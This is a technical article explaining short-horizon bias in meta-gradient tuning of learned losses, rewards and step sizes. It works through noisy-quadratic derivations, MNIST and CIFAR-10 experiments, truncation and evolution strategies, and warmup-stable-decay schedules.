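# Short-horizon bias in meta-gradient optimization of losses, rewards and step sizes

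## How an objective is learned, and why training is judged a few steps ahead

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights. At each step, a program measures how badly the network is doing with a formula called the loss, then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its actions, the program shifts the weights to raise a reward instead. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move each time. Engineers have usually chosen the loss, the reward and the step size by hand, with much trial and error.

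A computer can also choose the loss or step size by training a network with a candidate, checking how well the network turned out, adjusting the candidate and training again. The search may need thousands of adjustments, each requiring a whole training run, so researchers usually check the network after a short stretch of training. Settings that look best at that point are often worse than others by the end of a long run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) first demonstrated this effect, for step sizes, and named it short-horizon bias.

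### The inner and outer loops

Take a small image classifier as the learner, and write $\theta$ for its weights. Its ordinary training is the inner loop, a sequence of updates

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, \eta) = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta_t).$$

Here $L_\eta$ is a loss with adjustable weights $\eta$ of its own. It might be a second, smaller network that takes the classifier's output and the correct label and returns a number. The weights $\eta$ are the meta-parameters, and $L_\eta$ is a learned objective. In the simplest case, the loss is ordinary and $\eta$ is the step size $\alpha$.

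The outer loop adjusts $\eta$. For that it needs a fixed score $F$ that does not depend on $\eta$, such as the classifier's error on images held back from training. (Without a fixed score, the outer loop could succeed by making the loss zero everywhere.) If training lasts $T$ updates, the quantity to minimize is

$$J_T(\eta) = F(\theta_T(\eta)).$$

The full meta-objective scores the final weights $\theta_T$, which depend on $\eta$ through every one of the $T$ updates. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) set the problem up this way in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* and observe that the ordinary practice of tuning $\eta$ by hand is a special case. Others add up the scores along the whole run instead of taking only the last one. The difference is smaller than it looks, since the final score equals the starting score plus all the step-to-step changes.

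To improve $\eta$ by gradient descent, the program needs the derivative of $J_T$ with respect to $\eta$, the meta-gradient. The chain rule gives it in two parts:

$$\frac{dJ_T}{d\eta} = \nabla F(\theta_T)^{\top} \frac{d\theta_T}{d\eta}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta_t}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \eta}.$$

The last term is the direct effect of $\eta$ on the current update. The term before it carries forward $\eta$'s effect on all earlier updates. The recursion starts from zero if the initial weights do not depend on $\eta$.

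With a single update, the recursion reduces to a single product, and researchers still use this version. For example, *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) describes a method for agents that learn from recorded data. The method takes one gradient step on one batch, scores the result on another, and uses that score to adjust a coefficient of the loss.

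### Why researchers cut the run short

Truncation means replacing $J_T$ with

$$J_K(\eta) = F(\theta_K(\eta)), \qquad K \ll T.$$

The stretch of $K$ updates is called an unroll, and the horizon is the number of updates the score takes into account. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) gives three reasons for judging training only a few steps ahead.

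One reason for judging training only a few steps ahead is memory. The derivative is usually computed by backpropagation, which works from the end of the run back to the start, so the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every update. Kemaev and colleagues put the peak memory at $T$ times the combined size of the activations, the weights and the optimizer's internal state. Their own method reorganizes the calculation and cuts memory use more than tenfold in some set-ups, which allows a longer unroll on the same hardware. Another option is to carry $d\theta_t/d\eta$ along during training, which avoids storing the history. But the memory and computation this requires grow with the number of meta-parameters times the number of weights. It was practical for Wu and colleagues because they tuned only two numbers, but it is infeasible for a learned loss with thousands of weights. *PERK*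 (2025), a language-model method that trains a small adapter inside its inner loop, saves memory by differentiating through only part of that loop, which makes the meta-gradient somewhat less accurate.

Compute is another reason to look only a few steps ahead. Each unroll yields one adjustment of $\eta$, so a full unroll of a 10,000-update run requires 10,000 inner updates before $\eta$ changes at all. With unrolls of $K = 100$ updates, the same amount of computation allows a hundred adjustments.

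The third reason is that long unrolls give bad gradients. The recursion above multiplies one matrix per update, and a product of thousands of matrices tends to shrink toward zero or explode. The meta-objective can also become so jagged that its slope at one point doesn't predict its value nearby.

### Restarting, or letting training continue

There are two ways to truncate, and they leave out different things.

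In the first, the program trains the classifier from fresh weights for $K$ updates, scores it, adjusts $\eta$, then discards the classifier and starts again. The outer loop gets no information about training after update $K$, even though most of the updates in a full run happen then and the gradients may behave quite differently. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe the consequence for learned optimizers, which are small networks that compute the weight updates in place of a hand-written rule. Constant restarts use compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well, and the later steps, where it tends to fail, get too little training.

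In the second approach, the classifier trains without interruption. Every so often the program scores the current weights and differentiates back through only the latest $K$ updates, treating the weights before that point as constants. The scores now cover late training too, but the derivative omits any effect a setting has more than $K$ updates later. Suppose that $\eta$ at update 500 makes an agent explore, which lowers reward immediately but raises it at update 3,000. With $K = 20$, the derivative of a score at update 520 includes the initial drop. At update 3,000, the derivative goes back only to update 2,980, so it doesn't attribute the later gain to $\eta$ at update 500.

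This continuing form is the usual one when $\eta$ changes during the run it is meant to help. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, describe such methods as tracking the learner, meaning that they keep adjusting $\eta$ as training proceeds rather than looking for one best fixed value. As a side effect, the weights at any moment depend partly on older values of $\eta$, which Vicol and colleagues call hysteresis.

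A one-weight example shows the effect of the second kind of truncation. Let the loss be $\theta^2/2$ and the step size be $\eta$. Each update multiplies the weight by $(1-\eta)$, so $\theta_T = (1-\eta)^T\theta_0$. The true derivative of the final weight with respect to $\eta$ is $-T(1-\eta)^{T-1}\theta_0$. Differentiating through only the last $K$ updates gives $-K(1-\eta)^{T-1}\theta_0$, which has the right sign but only $K/T$ of the true size. This error hardly matters. Restarting does no harm here either, because $\eta = 1$ reaches the minimum in one step and is therefore optimal at any horizon.

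*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) gives a more general reassuring result. The error from keeping only the last $K$ updates shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, provided the inner loop ends up near a minimum around which the loss is strongly convex (it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount). This condition is demanding for a neural network. A learner in the middle of training is not near a minimum, and Grosse (2022) points out in the lecture slides *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* that large networks typically have a whole surface of equally good solutions. The loss does not curve at all along such a surface.

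### Evolution strategies

The outer loop can also do without derivatives of the inner loop. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate a gradient by trying random variations. The program draws $N$ random perturbations $\epsilon^{(i)}$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, adds each to $\eta$, trains a learner with each result, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon^{(i)} J(\eta + \epsilon^{(i)}).$$

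Perturbations that lead to a high loss get more weight in the sum, so $\hat g$ points, on average, toward higher loss, and the outer loop moves $\eta$ in the opposite direction. $\hat g$ estimates the gradient of $J$ averaged over the neighborhood of $\eta$, rather than of $J$ itself. This smoothing often helps because $J$ can be very jagged.

The basic estimator is very noisy. If the loss is about 100 and a perturbation changes it by 1, the perturbation enters the sum with a weight of 101, nearly all of which has nothing to do with the change. Antithetic pairs deal with this. For each $\epsilon$ the program also tries $-\epsilon$, and uses only the difference:

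$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2} \epsilon^{(i)}\left[J(\eta + \epsilon^{(i)}) - J(\eta - \epsilon^{(i)})\right].$$

Now the weight is 101 minus 99, and the common 100 has dropped out.

ES needs no stored history, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the unroll, and it works even where the score has no derivative. But Vuorio and colleagues note that the number of samples it needs grows with the number of parameters being adjusted. ES is often used to learn whole reinforcement learning algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, use it for most of theirs, and note that the score is often the agent's return at the end of training. Every sample then requires a complete run, so people truncate ES as well. Scoring each perturbation after $K$ updates introduces the same bias as truncated backpropagation,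 because the bias comes from where the score stops and not from how the slope is estimated.

### When the learned objective is a reward

Several of the cases concern agents, which need a few more terms. An agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The return is the sum of rewards it collects, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

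With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. These steps are actions in the environment, so $\gamma$ limits how far ahead the agent plans within its task, whereas $K$ is a number of updates to the agent's weights. A method can therefore combine a $\gamma$ close to 1 with a small $K$, or a low $\gamma$ with a large $K$.

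Agents often learn by policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to the return that came with them:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

If the rewards inside $G$ come from a learned function $r_\eta$, then $\eta$ affects the update, and the chain rule applies as it did for the classifier.

Why give an agent any reward other than the one its designer cares about? The question goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, state it formally. The designer has a fixed objective reward $R_O$. The agent acts on some other reward $r_\eta$, and the designer looks for

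$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_\eta \; \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N} R_O(s_t) \,\Big|\, r_\eta\Big],$$

the agent's reward that brings in the most of the designer's. This is the optimal reward problem. For an agent with unlimited foresight and a perfect model of its world, $r_\eta = R_O$ would do. Real agents have limits, and *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by the same three researchers, makes the case that a well-chosen internal reward can compensate for them. One of their test worlds is a small grid in which a bird looks for worms at the ends of corridors, and the designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. A bird that plans only a move or two ahead gets no guidance from that reward when the worm is farther off. A reward that also paid for visiting places it had not been to lately could bring it within range.

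The average in that formula runs over an unlimited future. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) use the finite counterpart, the lifetime return, which is all the task reward an agent collects over every episode (one complete attempt at the task), from its random initial weights to the end of training. A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, but they too had to cut off the meta-gradient after a limited number of updates.

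### The short score as a proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target, and the $K$-step score is a good example. The score is useful as a rough filter, because a step size that makes training diverge within ten updates will not do well after ten thousand. But the outer loop searches for the $\eta$ with the best score at step $K$, and some choices of $\eta$ that improve that score worsen the result at step $T$.

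Short-horizon bias can affect how much an agent learns to explore. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers agents that get a few free episodes to explore a new task before their rewards start to count. How much they should explore after that depends on how many episodes count. An agent with many episodes left can gain by giving up reward now to learn a better policy, while one with few left should collect what reward it can with what it already knows. An outer loop that scores agents over a short period will therefore favor too little exploration for a long one, even if it optimizes perfectly.

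The better the outer loop optimizes, the more reliably it shows short-horizon bias, which is the strongest sign that Goodhart's law is at work. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on a weak outer loop that gets stuck at good settings, since improving it would then make training worse. Grosse says some papers wrongly reported success at tuning step sizes because they had not optimized their meta-objective well enough. The bias disappears when training is meant to be short, as when a model must learn a new category from a handful of examples, because $K$ then equals $T$.

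Two other kinds of failure can look similar. Random error is one. If $\hat g_K$ is an estimate of the $K$-step gradient that is right on average, its distance from the gradient that matters splits into

$$\hat g_K - \nabla J_T = (\hat g_K - \nabla J_K) + (\nabla J_K - \nabla J_T).$$

The first bracket is noise from random batches of data, sampled actions or ES perturbations, and it shrinks with more samples. The second is short-horizon bias, which more samples will not reduce. A larger $K$ should eventually reduce it, though perhaps not smoothly. For backpropagation truncated to a window of updates, Vuorio and colleagues see no reason to expect the bias to fall steadily as the window grows.

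The other problem is overfitting to the training tasks. A loss learned on a few simple games may do badly on a new game even when training on it lasts as long as it did on the original games. Goldie and colleagues test for this by running their learned algorithms in unfamiliar environments. One remedy they try is to copy an algorithm into a smaller network that cannot reproduce all its quirks. This probably would not cure short-horizon bias, because the smaller network could still reproduce the bias toward quick results.

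In principle, changing only the run length or only the tasks would easily separate their effects, but in practice both often change at once. Huang and colleagues train their optimizers on four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images, with a one-layer network, and then use the optimizers to train language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. If an optimizer fails on the language models, the cause may be the longer run or the new task, and a longer run on the small images would help to show which.

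## A step size tuned on a short look-ahead: the noisy quadratic and small neural networks

Wu and colleagues kept the learner and its task fixed and varied only the horizon, so a change of task can't explain their results. They also made the outer loop's job about as easy as possible. It tuned only a step size and a momentum setting, or a simple schedule, with far more computation than anyone would use in practice. It still chose step sizes several orders of magnitude too small. To explain why, they used a problem simple enough to solve analytically.

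### The noisy quadratic

Near its minimum, a smooth loss looks roughly like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The noisy quadratic treats the bowl as the whole problem. Each weight $\theta_i$ has its own curvature $h_i$, and the true minimum is at zero. At every update, though, the learner gets the slope of a bowl with the right shape in slightly the wrong place:

$$\hat L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\theta_i - c_i)^2, \qquad c_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_i^2).$$

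The random shift $c_i$ represents the mini-batch, the small random sample of data used for each update. Real losses are not quadratic, but Wu and colleagues point out that training methods built on quadratic approximations can fit deep networks in far fewer updates than ordinary training. The quadratic therefore probably includes much of what makes ordinary training slow. They also make the restrictive assumption that the noise lines up with the directions of curvature.

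Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight down the slope of the latest mini-batch. Leaving out the subscript,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha h(\theta - c) = (1-\alpha h)\,\theta + \alpha h\, c.$$

Write $A$ for the mean square of the weight, $\mathbb E[\theta^2]$. When we square the right-hand side and average, the cross term drops out, because $c$ has mean zero and does not depend on $\theta$. That leaves

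$$A' = (1-\alpha h)^2 A + \alpha^2 h^2 \sigma^2.$$

The first term is the old error, which shrinks at each update as long as $\alpha h$ is below 2. The second is fresh noise, which grows with the square of the step size. With a fixed $\alpha$, the shrinkage and the noise eventually balance at $A = \alpha h\sigma^2/(2-\alpha h)$, and the error stops falling. A smaller step size lowers this final error but takes longer to reach it.

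The expected loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i(A_i + \sigma_i^2)$. The step size does not affect the $\sigma_i^2$ term, so the relevant quantity is the excess loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i A_i$.

### The greedy step size

With a horizon of one update, the outer loop picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest loss after the next step. Substituting the recursion into the excess loss, differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ and setting the result to zero gives

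$$\alpha_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}.$$

In one dimension this reduces to $\alpha = A/\big(h(A+\sigma^2)\big)$. When the error is large compared with the noise, the greedy step size is close to $1/h$, which would jump straight to the minimum. The step size shrinks as the error falls. Substituting this $\alpha$ into the recursion gives $1/A' = 1/A + 1/\sigma^2$, so the error falls roughly as one over the number of updates.

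Wu and colleagues prove that in one dimension, no sequence of step sizes reaches a lower final loss than the greedy one, whatever the horizon. The intuition, which Grosse gives, is that the single number $A$ describes the whole state of training, and a smaller $A$ now always allows a smaller $A$ later, so accepting a higher loss now gains nothing. The same holds in many dimensions if the curvature and the noise are equal in all of them, because every coordinate then behaves the same way.

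Greedy choices are also optimal when there is no noise, even if the curvature is uneven, but only if the outer loop sets both the step size and the momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next one. The greedy choices then reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method could reach at each step. Without momentum, greedy step sizes can be suboptimal. For example, if there is no noise and two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.01, a step of size 1 removes the error in the steep direction, and a second step of size 100 removes it in the shallow one. But if the errors in these directions start with mean squares of 1 and 1,000, the greedy first step is about 1.1, which leaves some error in both directions, and the greedy learner is still zigzagging many updates later.

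When there is noise and the curvature is uneven, one number no longer describes the state. Two sets of weights can have the same loss now and very different losses after further training, because error takes a few updates to remove in a steep direction and hundreds in a shallow one.

### A two-dimensional example

We keep the curvatures $h = (1, 0.01)$, add noise with $\sigma^2 = (1, 100)$, and start from mean squares $A = (1, 1000)$. The initial excess loss is $\tfrac12(1 + 10) = 5.5$, 5 of which is in the shallow direction.

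The greedy step size at the start is $1.1/2.0011$, or about 0.55. Compare that with holding $\alpha = 1$ for 200 updates and then decaying it over ten more, using steps of $1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/11$. This is the excess loss under each:

| Updates | Greedy | $\alpha = 1$, then decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 5.40 |
| 6 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| 7 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| 200 | 2.84 | 0.59 |
| 210 | 2.78 | 0.13 |

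The greedy schedule gives a lower loss for the first six updates. Its loss is higher from the seventh update on, and about twenty times as high at the end.

With $\alpha = 1$, each update replaces the error in the steep direction with fresh noise, so $A_1$ stays at 1 and contributes 0.5 to the loss for all 200 updates. $A_2$ shrinks by about 2% per update, from 1,000 to about 18 by update 200. The ten decaying steps then cut $A_1$ from 1 to $1/11$, which removes most of the remaining loss.

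The greedy schedule immediately removes the steep direction's half point of loss by shrinking the step size. Raising the step size again would bring back the noise, which always makes the loss one step ahead worse. The greedy step size settles near $2\times10^{-4}A_2$, roughly twice the error left in the shallow direction, $A_2$, multiplied by the square of that direction's curvature. Progress in the shallow direction therefore slows as the error shrinks, and $A_2$ falls like one over the number of updates instead of halving at regular intervals. At update 210 the step size is about 0.1. The greedy schedule would need around 9,000 updates to reach an excess loss of 0.13.

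### A thousand dimensions

Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison with 1,000 directions and with momentum. They chose a distribution of curvatures that is a worst case for conjugate gradient and, as in the two-dimensional example, set the noise by $\sigma_i^2 = 1/h_i$. They then optimized a full schedule of step sizes and momenta to minimize the expected loss at step 250, and compared it with the greedy schedule and with the best fixed step size and momentum.

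The fitted schedule reached a loss of 4.25, the fixed pair of settings reached 42.19, and the greedy schedule ended at 63.86. Adjusting the settings at every step for a one-step objective was therefore worse than keeping them fixed.

The losses along individual directions follow the pattern of the small example. Under the fitted schedule, the loss in the 50 steepest directions hardly fell at first, while the loss in the 50 shallowest fell a lot. After 50 steps the schedule began to lower the step size, and the total loss dropped sharply. The greedy schedule reduced the steep losses at once and then made little progress on the rest. Wu and colleagues capped the fitted schedule's step size so that no direction's loss could rise above its starting value. Without the cap, the best schedule let the loss grow very large for a while, which would be unstable on a real network. When they removed the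 noise, the greedy and fitted schedules coincided, as the theory predicts.

A longer look-ahead helps little if the outer loop measures the loss at the wrong time. Wu and colleagues also compared fixed step sizes by the loss after various numbers of updates, and small step sizes gave lower losses. When they added 50 updates with a decaying step size to the end of each run, larger step sizes gave lower losses, so the loss before the decay was a poor guide to the loss after it.

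### Offline tuning on MNIST

For real networks, Wu and colleagues used a version of stochastic meta-descent, a method that Schraudolph proposed in 1999 for adjusting step sizes by gradient descent. It carries the derivative $u = d\theta/d\alpha$ along during training. For plain SGD with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$, the earlier recursion for this derivative becomes

$$u_{t} = u_{t-1} - g_t - \alpha H_t u_{t-1},$$

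and the meta-gradient is $g_t \cdot u_{t-1}$. Schraudolph's original adjusted a separate step size for each weight and used approximations that bias the gradient. Wu and colleagues tuned one global step size with exact derivatives and took many outer-loop steps. They don't recommend this for practical use, since it costs far too much. They wanted any failure to come from the meta-objective and not from sloppy optimization of it.

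The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network with two layers of 100 units. The step size followed

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

and the outer loop chose the initial value $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$. It trained the network over and over from the same slightly trained starting point and scored the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps.

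Tuning over shorter horizons produced faster step-size decay. The best decay exponent for 100 steps was more than two orders of magnitude larger than the best for 20,000. When Wu and colleagues ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the one tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than three orders of magnitude higher. Schedules tuned over short horizons gave lower loss early in the run, but those tuned over longer horizons then overtook them. The differences in classification error were smaller, as expected on an easy dataset where the loss can keep falling long after the network classifies nearly every digit correctly. But the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained, and even the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

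The formula shows how a choice that is harmless at step 100 becomes disastrous later. Halving the step size within 100 steps requires an exponent of about 35, because $1.02^{35} \approx 2$. At step 20,000, the same exponent divides the step size by $5^{35}$, a number with 25 digits, and a 100-step score does not measure that later effect.

Meta-descent had trouble at the 20,000-step horizon, so Wu and colleagues compared horizons using the best schedules from a map of the meta-objective, which they built from 2,500 randomly sampled settings. The differences between horizons therefore don't depend on how well meta-descent worked.

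### Online tuning on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues adjusted the step size and momentum during training, so that the tuning could respond to the state of the network. They used the MNIST network again, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten categories. After every 10 training steps, the outer loop updated these two settings 100 times, each time based on a simulated look-ahead of 5 training updates. Adaptation continued for 25,000 steps, followed by another 25,000 with a steadily decaying step size.

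On both datasets, the outer loop quickly reduced the step size to a very small value, and training was much slower than with a hand-tuned fixed setting. This happened in every run, even though the runs started from widely different settings, so a bad starting point is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that very small step sizes scored well on the outer loop's objective.

Adjusting the step size continually did not prevent the bias, because at each adjustment a lower step size still gave a better loss five updates later. Grosse compares this to the familiar training curves of large image classifiers, where the error drops abruptly whenever the engineer cuts the step size. An outer loop with a short horizon cuts the step size as soon as doing so would produce such a drop.

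### Reusing one mini-batch

Noise in the look-ahead may cause the outer loop to set step sizes that are too small. Wu and colleagues tried removing this noise by using a single mini-batch for all five simulated updates. The step sizes then became very large, and training became unstable.

The noisy quadratic explains the reversal. With one mini-batch, the shift $c$ stays the same throughout the look-ahead, and the score measures the distance to $c$ instead of the distance to the true minimum. Each simulated update multiplies that distance by $(1-\alpha h)$ and adds no noise. For a horizon of one step, the choice that minimizes the expected score becomes

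$$\alpha_{\text{reused}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 (A_i+\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}.$$

The only change from the greedy formula is an extra $\sigma_i^2$ in the numerator, but it keeps the step size from decaying. The ordinary greedy step goes to zero as the true error does, while the reused-batch step stays near 1 in the two-dimensional example because each step has a new $c$ to move toward.

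A longer look-ahead makes the tuned step size worse if it reuses the same mini-batch. Starting from the example's initial state, the best constant step size over five updates is about 0.55 with fresh mini-batches and 1.71 with a reused one. In the actual run, where every update has new noise, a step size of 1.71 raises the steep direction's mean square from 1 to nearly 6, and a step size of 2 would make the error grow without limit.

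The same effect can occur with line searches, which test several step sizes on the current mini-batch and keep one that lowers its loss enough. In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) note that line searches tend to pick larger steps on mini-batches than on the full dataset. The larger steps may offset a greedy rule's tendency to take small ones, and Roulet and colleagues suggest this as one reason such methods have sometimes worked well in practice.

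### When a better outer loop makes the learner worse

Two errors can also cancel when a weak outer loop gets stuck at settings that happen to work. Wu and colleagues saw this in some of their early trials.

As an extreme case in the two-dimensional example, suppose the outer loop starts at $\alpha = 1$ and is too weak to change it. After 200 updates, the excess loss is 0.59. With an outer loop that optimizes its one-step objective perfectly at every update, the excess loss is 2.84, almost five times as high.

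This is why Wu and colleagues warn against relying on a weak outer loop. A researcher who tunes the outer optimizer until the results look good is indirectly choosing the step size by hand, so success at one level of outer-loop effort is weak evidence that the method works. A better test is to give the outer loop more steps and see whether the learner improves. If the meta-objective improves but the final result gets worse, the short horizon is a likely cause.

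The warning also applies to methods that don't set the step size explicitly. Adagrad, a widely used optimizer, divides its updates by the square root of a running sum of squared gradients, so its steps shrink over time without a schedule. A learned optimizer could learn to do the same. Grosse also points to other quantities that act as a hidden step size, such as the small constant in the denominator of the Adam optimizer. The scale of a learned loss is another, because under plain SGD, halving the loss has the same effect as halving the step size.

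In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. They therefore suggest that a short horizon might be safe if larger batches removed the noise, or if a preconditioner, which rescales the gradient direction by direction, evened out the curvature. Others keep the unrolls short and change the gradient estimator instead, as Huang and colleagues do with persistent evolution strategies.

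### Greedy tuning without noise

Later work casts doubt on the hope that larger batches would help. Roulet and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the full dataset at every step, which removes mini-batch noise. They compared a well-tuned constant step size with a line search and with a rule that minimizes a quadratic approximation of the loss at each step. These two greedy rules often reduced the loss more in a single step than the constant step size did, but they did worse over the whole run.

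A fixed quadratic can't produce this result by the mechanism that Roulet and colleagues propose, because the curvature of a real network changes as it trains. They follow the sharpness $\lambda$, the curvature in the steepest direction, together with the displacement $x$ along that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta_t(a - b x_t^2),$$

where $\eta_t$ is now the step size and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. With a constant step size, $x$ shrinks as long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, and the sharpness creeps up. Once $\eta\lambda$ passes 2, $x$ starts to grow. A large $x$ makes the last bracket negative, and the sharpness comes down again. The network ends up hovering around $\lambda = 2/\eta$, with its loss bouncing about a little.

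A greedy rule avoids the bouncing by keeping $\eta\lambda$ just below 2. Then $x$ stays small and nothing limits the sharpness, so it rises, the rule sets a smaller step, and the sharpness rises further. In the experiments the greedy step sizes fell by three orders of magnitude. Roulet and colleagues got much better results by roughly doubling the greedy step, which gives up immediate progress to limit the sharpness. On full batches this matched or beat the tuned constant step size in most cases. On mini-batches the advantage faded, and at some batch sizes the plain greedy rule did better.

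So noise is necessary for the bias in Wu and colleagues' quadratic, but not in neural networks generally. Uneven curvature matters even more than their example suggests. *The High Line* (Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi et al., 2024) analyzes SGD on high-dimensional least-squares problems and proves that the greedy step size, the one with the best immediate effect, can be arbitrarily slower than the best fixed one. The greedy step size settles at a value on the order of the smallest curvature divided by the average of the squared curvatures, while the best fixed step size is one over the average curvature. If half the directions have curvature 1 and half have 0.01, the greedy step size is roughly 0.02 and the best fixed one is roughly 1.98.

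Step-size warmup, which means starting with small steps and increasing them, gives another example that does not need noise. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models of 60 to 350 million weights with different warmup lengths and step sizes. At high peak step sizes, a run with a longer warmup could start out worse than one with a shorter warmup and overtake it well after both warmups had finished. In their best runs of 128,000 steps, warmup lasted between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, far longer than the warmup that would have looked best early in training.

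They also explain this with a quadratic. In a direction where the peak step size times the curvature is close to 2, each update at the peak step size overshoots the minimum by nearly the full distance and removes almost no error. The smaller step sizes during warmup do remove this error, but they also slow progress somewhat in the shallow directions, which is why the long warmup looks bad at first.

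### Why high step sizes followed by decay do well

Many developers of large language models now use warmup-stable-decay, a schedule close to the one that performs best in the two-dimensional example. It raises the step size, holds it for most of the run and lowers it at the end. The loss typically falls slowly during the middle phase and steeply during the final one.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) accounts for this with a river valley, a loss surface with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) writes a simple version as

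$$\ell(x, y) = c(y) + \tfrac12 a(y)\,x^2.$$

Here $y$ is the position along the river and $x$ the distance up the side. A large step size makes faster progress in $y$ but keeps $x$ bouncing between the sides, which hides the progress. Lowering the step size lets $x$ settle. This is very close to Wu and colleagues' picture, except that here the floor can bend and the sides can change steepness. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) adds that when the river is very flat and nearly straight, momentum helps mainly by making larger step sizes usable. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, show that on some such surfaces a particular high step size eliminates the slowest part of the later decay.

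If the picture is right, a network training at a high step size has already made the progress that the decay appears to produce. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) provides good evidence for this. Its method, PACE, trains at a constant step size and returns an average of recent weights, which largely cancels the bouncing. On a language model with 124 million weights, ordinary runs that branched off at 50%, 75% and 100% of the training budget and decayed their step size to zero only reached the loss PACE already had at each point. Grosse asked what else an outer loop could measure to avoid the bias. The loss of the averaged weights is a reasonable candidate because it hides less of the progress. Over five updates, though, there may be too little progress to detect.

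The schedule's success doesn't prove that real losses have river valleys. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) describes a competing explanation based on convex optimization. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) derives a similar schedule from a linear model with noisy labels and constant curvature. It calculates the step sizes that minimize the loss at the end of a run of $T$ updates. On hard tasks, where much of the error lies in shallow directions, the best schedule holds the largest stable step size for most of the run and then decays. The decay takes up a smaller share of the run as $T$ grows. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the number of decaying steps still increases with $T$. On easier tasks, the best schedule in Bordelon and Mori's model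 declines from the beginning, and its starting value is lower for longer runs.

### Short horizons do not always favor small steps

That last result seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. If smaller step sizes work better for long runs, tuning on a short run should produce one that is too large.

A step size tuned on a short look-ahead can be too small or too large for the full run, depending on how the step size changes afterward. In the two-dimensional example, if $\alpha$ must stay constant to the end, the best value is about 0.55 for a run of 5 updates, 1.2 for 50, 0.83 for 200 and 0.28 for 1,000. At first a longer run favors a larger step, because there is time to reduce the error in the shallow direction. Once that error is mostly gone, the remaining loss comes from noise, and only a smaller step can reduce it. If the step size decays at the end, the decay reduces the noise, so the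 earlier steps can be large.

Bordelon and Mori find both patterns in real networks. For an image classifier with a decaying schedule, the best initial step size was about the same at every run length. For a 125-million-weight language model, it fell as the runs got longer, even with decay. Researchers who tune a language model on short complete runs may therefore choose a step size that is too high for long ones, while an outer loop with a five-step look-ahead in the middle of a run will usually set it too low.

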